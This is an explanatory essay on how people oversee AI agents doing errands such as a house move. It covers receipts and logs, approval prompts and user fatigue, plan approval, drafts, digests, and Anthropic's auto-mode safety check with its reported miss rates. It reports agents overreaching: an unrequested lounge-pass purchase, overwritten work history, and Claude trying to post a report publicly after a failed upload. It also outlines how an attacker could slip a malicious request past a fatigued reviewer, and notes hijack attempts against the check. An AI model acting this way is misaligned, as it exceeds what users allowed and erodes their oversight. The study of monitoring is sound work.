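How long the record lasts can depend on the user. According to OpenAI's help page on archiving, a conversation and any connected-app data it used stay in the account until the user deletes the conversation, even if she archives it or disconnects the app. Deleting it removes the data, but she may also lose her most convenient record of what the agent did.

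OpenAI's "active sessions" security page can list devices, approximate locations and sign-in times, but not connected apps or sessions in other companies' apps. A user who checks it after a suspicious email can't tell from it whether an agent still has access to her inbox.

Microsoft lets people export or delete their Copilot history. *Manage your Copilot activity history in the privacy dashboard* describes separate spreadsheet exports for Copilot in Microsoft 365 apps and for Copilot Chat. "Activity" means what the user typed and how Copilot replied, so if Copilot wrongly replied that an email was sent, the export will contain the same error.

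Some products also send updates to the user. In October 2026, OpenAI began letting dots text some US subscribers. A text is easier to notice than a log, but it is still the agent's own account of what it did unless the surrounding software adds evidence.

OpenAI has also built a timeline that spans apps, but it covers the user's own activity. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can now keep tabs on what you're up to* (2026) reports that a feature called Computer History records what people do across websites and apps on a Mac, then turns it into memories and a timeline. A similar timeline of agents' actions would help people who use several agents. For now, their bank statements and sent-mail folders may give them the best overview, because these collect payments and messages no matter which company's agent sent them.

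### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A full log of the house move would contain the user's old and new addresses, the date her flat will be empty, her spending and her landlord's emails. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content and details that link records to a person. It recommends restricting access, collecting less data and limiting how long it is kept. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* describes a great risk that the data these tools collect will become a target for exploitation.

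Providers' staff may also be able to read some of it. OpenAI says that authorized employees can access user content when they need to, and that it logs this access. Meta plans a confidential version of Muse that encrypts the agent's whole workspace with a key only the user holds, which would prevent Meta from reading a log stored there. But a user who lost the key could also lose her evidence, unless she had saved receipts elsewhere.

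The log also affects people who never chose the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes showing an affected person only the action that involves them, the reason claimed for it, the responsible provider and the available remedy. The gym member whom an agent removed from a waiting list could then learn what happened without seeing the user's other bookings.

Keeping receipts for longer than raw logs would reduce the privacy risk. The software could delete screenshots and message texts after a few weeks but keep the £730 booking and its confirmation until the deadline for a dispute has passed. A receipt for a US debit payment should last at least three months, because the payment might not appear on a statement for a month and the 60-day reporting period begins only when the bank sends that statement.

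Removing an entry from a chained log normally breaks the chain. The software can avoid this by storing the content separately and putting only its digest in the chain. It should also add a long random value to the content before hashing it, since someone could otherwise work out a short entry such as "£640" by trying every likely price. If the user later erases her landlord's emails, the software deletes both the content and the random value but keeps the digest, so she can still show that nobody has altered the rest of the log.

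## Deciding when to ask the user, and about what

A receipt shows a user what her agent has done, but she needs to make some decisions before the agent acts, and its software has to work out which ones. If the software asks her too rarely, the agent will book and cancel things against her wishes, but if it asks too often, she will stop reading the questions.

### The rule for asking

Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her, or filled in a calendar entry, depending on which had the highest expected value. In simplified form, software should ask before acting if:

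(chance the user doesn't want the action) × (loss if she doesn't) > cost of interrupting her

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the user wants her broadband to end on the 21st. A mistake would cost her £120, so the expected loss is £12. Answering a question would take her ten seconds, worth about 6p at the earlier rate of £20 an hour, so the agent should ask. It should go ahead without asking only if it is more than 99.95% sure. If the agent is 95% sure that she wants a removal firm's advert moved to another folder, and a mistake would cost her 50p worth of time, the expected loss is 2.5p and it should move the advert without asking.

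How disruptive an interruption is also depends on its timing. LookOut waited longer to offer help with longer emails, because users spent more time on them before they wanted to schedule anything. Horvitz also advised that systems do less when they are uncertain. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether to accept a quote could collect the quotes without accepting one.

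*SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) applies a related three-way choice to AI agents, which execute an action, ask about it or refuse it.

### How one prompt affects the next

Horvitz's rule considers one decision at a time. Forty prompts can each pass the test and still be too many together, because each one may lower the user's attention to the next. The rule also assumes that she answers correctly. A better version would be:

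(chance the action is unwanted) × (chance she notices) × (loss) > cost of reading + expected loss from later prompts she reads less carefully

The last term is hard to estimate. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, refusals of a dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. If the prompts caused the fall and it was steady, each one reduced the chance of catching a later dangerous action by roughly a quarter of a percentage point, which adds up over a day.

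Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect with 125 possible actions by coding agents. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 requests perfectly, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. Asking about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Under the best policy, the agent asked about roughly 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption.

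The simulation also suggests how an attacker could exploit user fatigue. Under a policy of asking about 88% of routine actions, a malicious request placed after 50 harmless actions had a 40% chance of getting through. Under a policy of asking about 26% of them, the attack failed until about 100 harmless actions came before the request.

Software that asks less has to decide which requests to leave out. Suppose a user has answered 50 prompts and would now refuse only 5% of dangerous requests. A filter starts letting routine actions run without asking her, which restores her refusal rate to 17%. If the filter still asks her about a share *f* of the dangerous actions, she catches more of them than before when:

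0.17 × *f* > 0.05, so *f* > 0.05 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 29%

The filter could therefore let through up to 71% of dangerous actions without reducing the number she catches. The 71% figure assumes that removing routine prompts restores her attention, which the experiment didn't test. If she is tired or in a hurry for other reasons, her refusal rate may stay low. The figure also assumes that the dangerous requests she still sees are as easy to recognize as the ones the filter lets through.

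The 29% threshold applies only to someone who has already answered many prompts. Overall, the testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. To beat that average, the filter would have to show the user more than 80% of dangerous commands (13.6 ÷ 17).

Yan's experiment with simulated errands was a small test of the assumption that people pay more attention when they get fewer prompts. People who saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer passed on blocked 54% of those that went beyond the task. People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 60%, a difference that could easily be chance, so fewer prompts didn't make people refuse more. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so filtering could still help over a longer session.

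Even with a perfect filter, a user who behaved like the testers would refuse only 17% of dangerous requests. Asking less often can make prompts more effective, but they are still not a strong defence.

Also, no single filter would suit everyone. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions in each role. It labeled 87 of them safe as the pragmatic reviewer but only 45 as the cautious one.

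### Asking better questions

Even a single question can waste the user's attention. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited agents to one, two or three optional questions per task in customer service and shopping. They scored the burden on the user by counting the questions and adding a penalty for each one that was hard to read or not worth asking. They considered a question worth asking if the answer isn't already in the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task requires it, and the user can supply it. For example, an agent that can find the end date of a tenancy in the user's email should look it up there, and ask her whether she minds a week without broadband.

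Across eight models, the limits reduced the burden by 36% to 73%, while the agents kept 86% to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. Checking each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers reduced the burden by another 13%, with little further drop in score. When people compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, their judgment of which took more effort matched the burden score 75% of the time.

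Language models played the users, and they don't get tired, so the experiment shows what agents lose by asking less but not whether people answer more carefully when asked less often. An agent that had used up its questions had to carry on without asking, which would be a bad way to handle a payment. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations required by the service's rules from the limit, and consumer agents would need a similar exemption.

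### Approving a plan

An agent can replace many prompts with a single decision by asking the user to approve a plan. The plan for the house move might include "cancel the broadband from the 21st", written in ordinary language and shown to the user before the agent does anything. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands, so they seem to engage with the plans.

The experimental evidence is less encouraging. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could supervise each step, some could do both and some neither.

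Editing made the plans slightly worse on average. It raised the success rate of one flawed plan, for two currency exchanges, from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people damaged plans that were already correct. The agent set an alarm correctly 89% to 95% of the time with its own plan, and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it. People also reported more mental effort when they were involved in both stages.

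People were poor at recognizing flawed plans. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones, depending on the plan and the group. Some flaws were hard for an ordinary user to see. For example, the currency plan put two transactions in one step, and the software carried out only one.

A correct plan doesn't guarantee correct work either. In the travel task, the plan was right but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time alone and 23% when people supervised the steps. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so current agents would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it is less clear that people have become better at spotting the ones that remain.

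Long tasks can also include checkpoints. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) points out that Horvitz's rule doesn't cover tasks in which one mistake spoils later steps. For example, if each step has a 3% chance of error, a 30-step task has about a 60% chance of at least one error. A user who checks only at the end may have to redo most of the work. Checking every ten steps limits this to at most ten steps for each error she finds.

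Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checkpoints to minimize total time, including the time spent finding and fixing errors. In a test with 48 people, 39 preferred these checkpoints to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. But the model assumes that people can redo a bad step, and they can't take back an email to a landlord. An agent that sends messages therefore also needs a checkpoint immediately before each one, even if that takes longer.

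### Rules for each kind of action

Users could also set rules in advance, such as one for spending and another for messages. Pochampally and colleagues recommend separate settings for different tasks because the students in their study wanted much more control over an email than over a schedule.

In Yan's experiment, however, people who wrote such rules blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, because they usually chose "ask", which postponed the decision. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" rules blocked 31 excessive actions. The rules reduced the number of prompts but took time to write, so they didn't reliably save time overall, though they should save more with longer use.

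Yan's four categories, such as spending and deleting, were also quite broad. A rule about spending applies equally to a necessary taxi and an unnecessary lounge pass. The agent took actions outside the categories without asking, and ending a broadband contract doesn't clearly fall into any of them. A rule such as "book a removal for up to £700, and ask before ending any contract" would be more useful, but the user has to anticipate the problem to write it.

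The software then has to recognize which rule applies. Yan tested a model that sorted agents' tools by their descriptions. When it enforced a simulated "never" rule, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share stopped unnecessarily to 7%.

### Predicting the user's answer

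An assistant could instead learn from a user's past decisions and answer permission requests for her. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* built such a system from about 200 people's decisions on sharing personal data with imaginary tools. The system predicted their choices with 85.1% accuracy. When it answered only the requests it was confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of all requests to the user.

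The headline accuracy is less impressive than it looks because about 69% of the decisions in the test were to share, so approving every request would have been right about 69% of the time. Without any record of a person's decisions, the predictor scored 66.9%. It also granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. The test included only answers of "always" or "never" and left out cases where people wanted to decide again next time, which are probably the hardest to predict.

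A more basic problem is that past choices can be a poor guide to what someone wants. Participants often shared more than the task needed. When they wrongly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a predictor trained on these choices would learn to share it too. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the user may just be tired. Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts, so a predictor that approved everything would match them 97% of the time without stopping any action.

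Prediction seems better suited to low-stakes choices, where the user can see and correct the prediction. In the house move, the agent could guess that she prefers a morning slot, but it shouldn't infer from ten approved emails that she would approve an apology to her landlord.

### Drafts, delays and dry runs

Other designs add a step between the agent's decision and its effect. An agent can write a message and leave it as a draft that only the user can send. LookOut did something similar in 1999, filling in an appointment for the user to edit and save. The restriction works best if the agent has permission to create drafts but not to send them.

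A draft shows the user the recipient and the full text in her usual email program. She can still press "send" without reading it, but she will probably know that she sent something. Pochampally and colleagues' results support showing an email before sending it, but they don't show that people catch more errors in drafts than in prompts. Drafts would also be tedious for routine messages, such as telling two firms that she has chosen another.

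A delay lets the agent act without asking and gives the user time to cancel, but it protects her only if she finds out before the delay ends. If she looks at her phone once an hour and the agent acts at a random moment, she has about a one in six chance of seeing the notification within ten minutes. A delay of an hour would nearly always be enough, unless she is asleep, but the removal firm might give the slot to someone else in the meantime.

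Of the 290 reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved problems with user review, mostly because people had turned on automatic approval. A dry run, in which the software works out an action's effects before making them permanent, would help when a prompt shows only a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that rolls back a command if the approver blocks it and tells the agent why. The approver can therefore judge what the command did rather than guess from its text.

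An agent can roll back changes to files, but not arrangements with a removal firm. The nearest equivalent for a website is to fill in the form and stop at the final page, so that the user could see the end date and the £120 charge before the agent submits anything. The user won't see the charge this way if the site reveals it only after submission.

### Digests

A digest groups several actions or questions into one message, perhaps sent each evening. It suits matters that can wait and lets the user deal with them when she has time. No published experiment seems to have compared digests with prompts for consumer agents, so the case for digests rests mostly on evidence about interruptions.

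How often to send a digest depends on how long the user has to reverse the actions it covers. If she can withdraw the broadband cancellation within two weeks, a daily digest leaves her enough time, while a monthly one could arrive too late. No digest, however frequent, would let her take back an email that reveals when her flat will be empty.

The digest should be a short list of receipts rather than the agent's own summary, or it will repeat the agent's mistakes.

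### How auto mode works

Auto mode is Anthropic's automated substitute for most approval prompts. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. On 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans the following week.

In the version that Anthropic described in March 2026, actions such as reading files or editing project files skipped the check. For other actions, a separate model read the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the proposed one. It didn't see the agent's explanations, so they couldn't influence its decision. It also didn't see web pages or files the agent had read, which might contain hidden instructions from an attacker.

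The check first ran a fast filter that flagged any action that might be dangerous. A slower filter then rechecked the flagged actions and blocked those it still classified as risky. The agent received the reason for each block and looked for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompted the user.

Anthropic tested the March version of the check on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

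In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history. It could misread "Sort out my move" in the same way. The check also doesn't have access to what the agent has read, so if the end of the tenancy appears only in the landlord's email, the check can't detect that the 21st is too early.

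Anthropic has strengthened the check since March. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the check with synthetic examples, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude models in auto mode succeeded. That result is weak evidence of how much the check adds, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check.

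Anthropic compared flagged sessions from real use in May and June 2026 and found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of auto mode sessions and 6.3% of manually approved ones. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, as deleting rows from a company's live database would. The gap appeared at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

Besides lacking random assignment, the comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so the percentages aren't rates for all sessions.

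Comparing only flagged sessions could also create a gap where none exists. Suppose manual and auto mode have the same number of sessions, and 63 in each mode cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents attempt more when left alone, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions are 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic hasn't published the numbers needed to rule this out. Still, the results agree with the tester experiment, in which the check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, so auto mode probably prevents more harm than typical manual approval. Anthropic doesn't consider it a substitute for careful review and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

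### Preventing harm and keeping the user informed

If that is right, automated checks create a dilemma, because they may protect users better while showing them less of what their agents do.

One view is that safety is what matters. People delegate a house move because they want it done, and many would rather not hear about it until it is. An automated check can examine actions at any hour, and it is as careful after 50 requests as it was at the start. Removing prompts also loses less knowledge than it seems to, since a user who taps "allow" without reading learns almost nothing. On this view, keeping prompts that people ignore mainly lets the provider say that the user agreed.

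The opposing view is that a user needs to know about many actions that aren't dangerous. She has to be at home when the removal crew her agent booked arrives, and have £630 ready. A check designed to stop destructive actions would let the booking through without telling her about the time or the price. It may also be bad at predicting what she wants. Yan's agent bought an airport lounge pass that nobody had asked for, which some people would like and others would resent paying for.

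Knowing what an agent has done also lets users correct it. A user who notices an unwanted purchase can narrow the agent's permissions, but will probably give it more to do if the purchase goes unnoticed. Users can learn from blocked actions too. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. If it had redirected the agent without telling the user, nothing would have leaked, but the user wouldn't have learned how the agent responds to a failed upload.

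Knowing what an agent has done can also matter to a user even when it wouldn't prevent a loss. If her landlord mentions an apology that the agent made in her name without her knowledge, she has lost some control over how she presents herself to other people, even if the apology was polite and did her no harm. Losing that control matters much less with a calendar entry than with a message about her feelings or mistakes.

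The safety argument supports no longer relying on prompts more strongly than it supports leaving users uninformed. An automated check can block a dangerous command without anyone's help, and the software can still tell the user about the booking afterwards. Safety and keeping her informed conflict more when an action passes the check but is irreversible and likely to matter to her. The apology is one example, and a draft would work better there than an automated check or an evening digest.

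Telling users afterwards works only if they read what they receive. If they ignore digests the way they ignore prompts, auto mode could remove one of their few chances to notice a booking. A provider that measures only harmful actions wouldn't detect this loss, and users who don't know about a booking won't complain about it.

To measure both effects, researchers could randomly assign people to manual approval, automated checks, or automated checks with a daily digest, and plant the same harmful and unwanted actions in each group. After a week, they could count how many of the planted actions went ahead and give participants a recognition test on what their agents had done.
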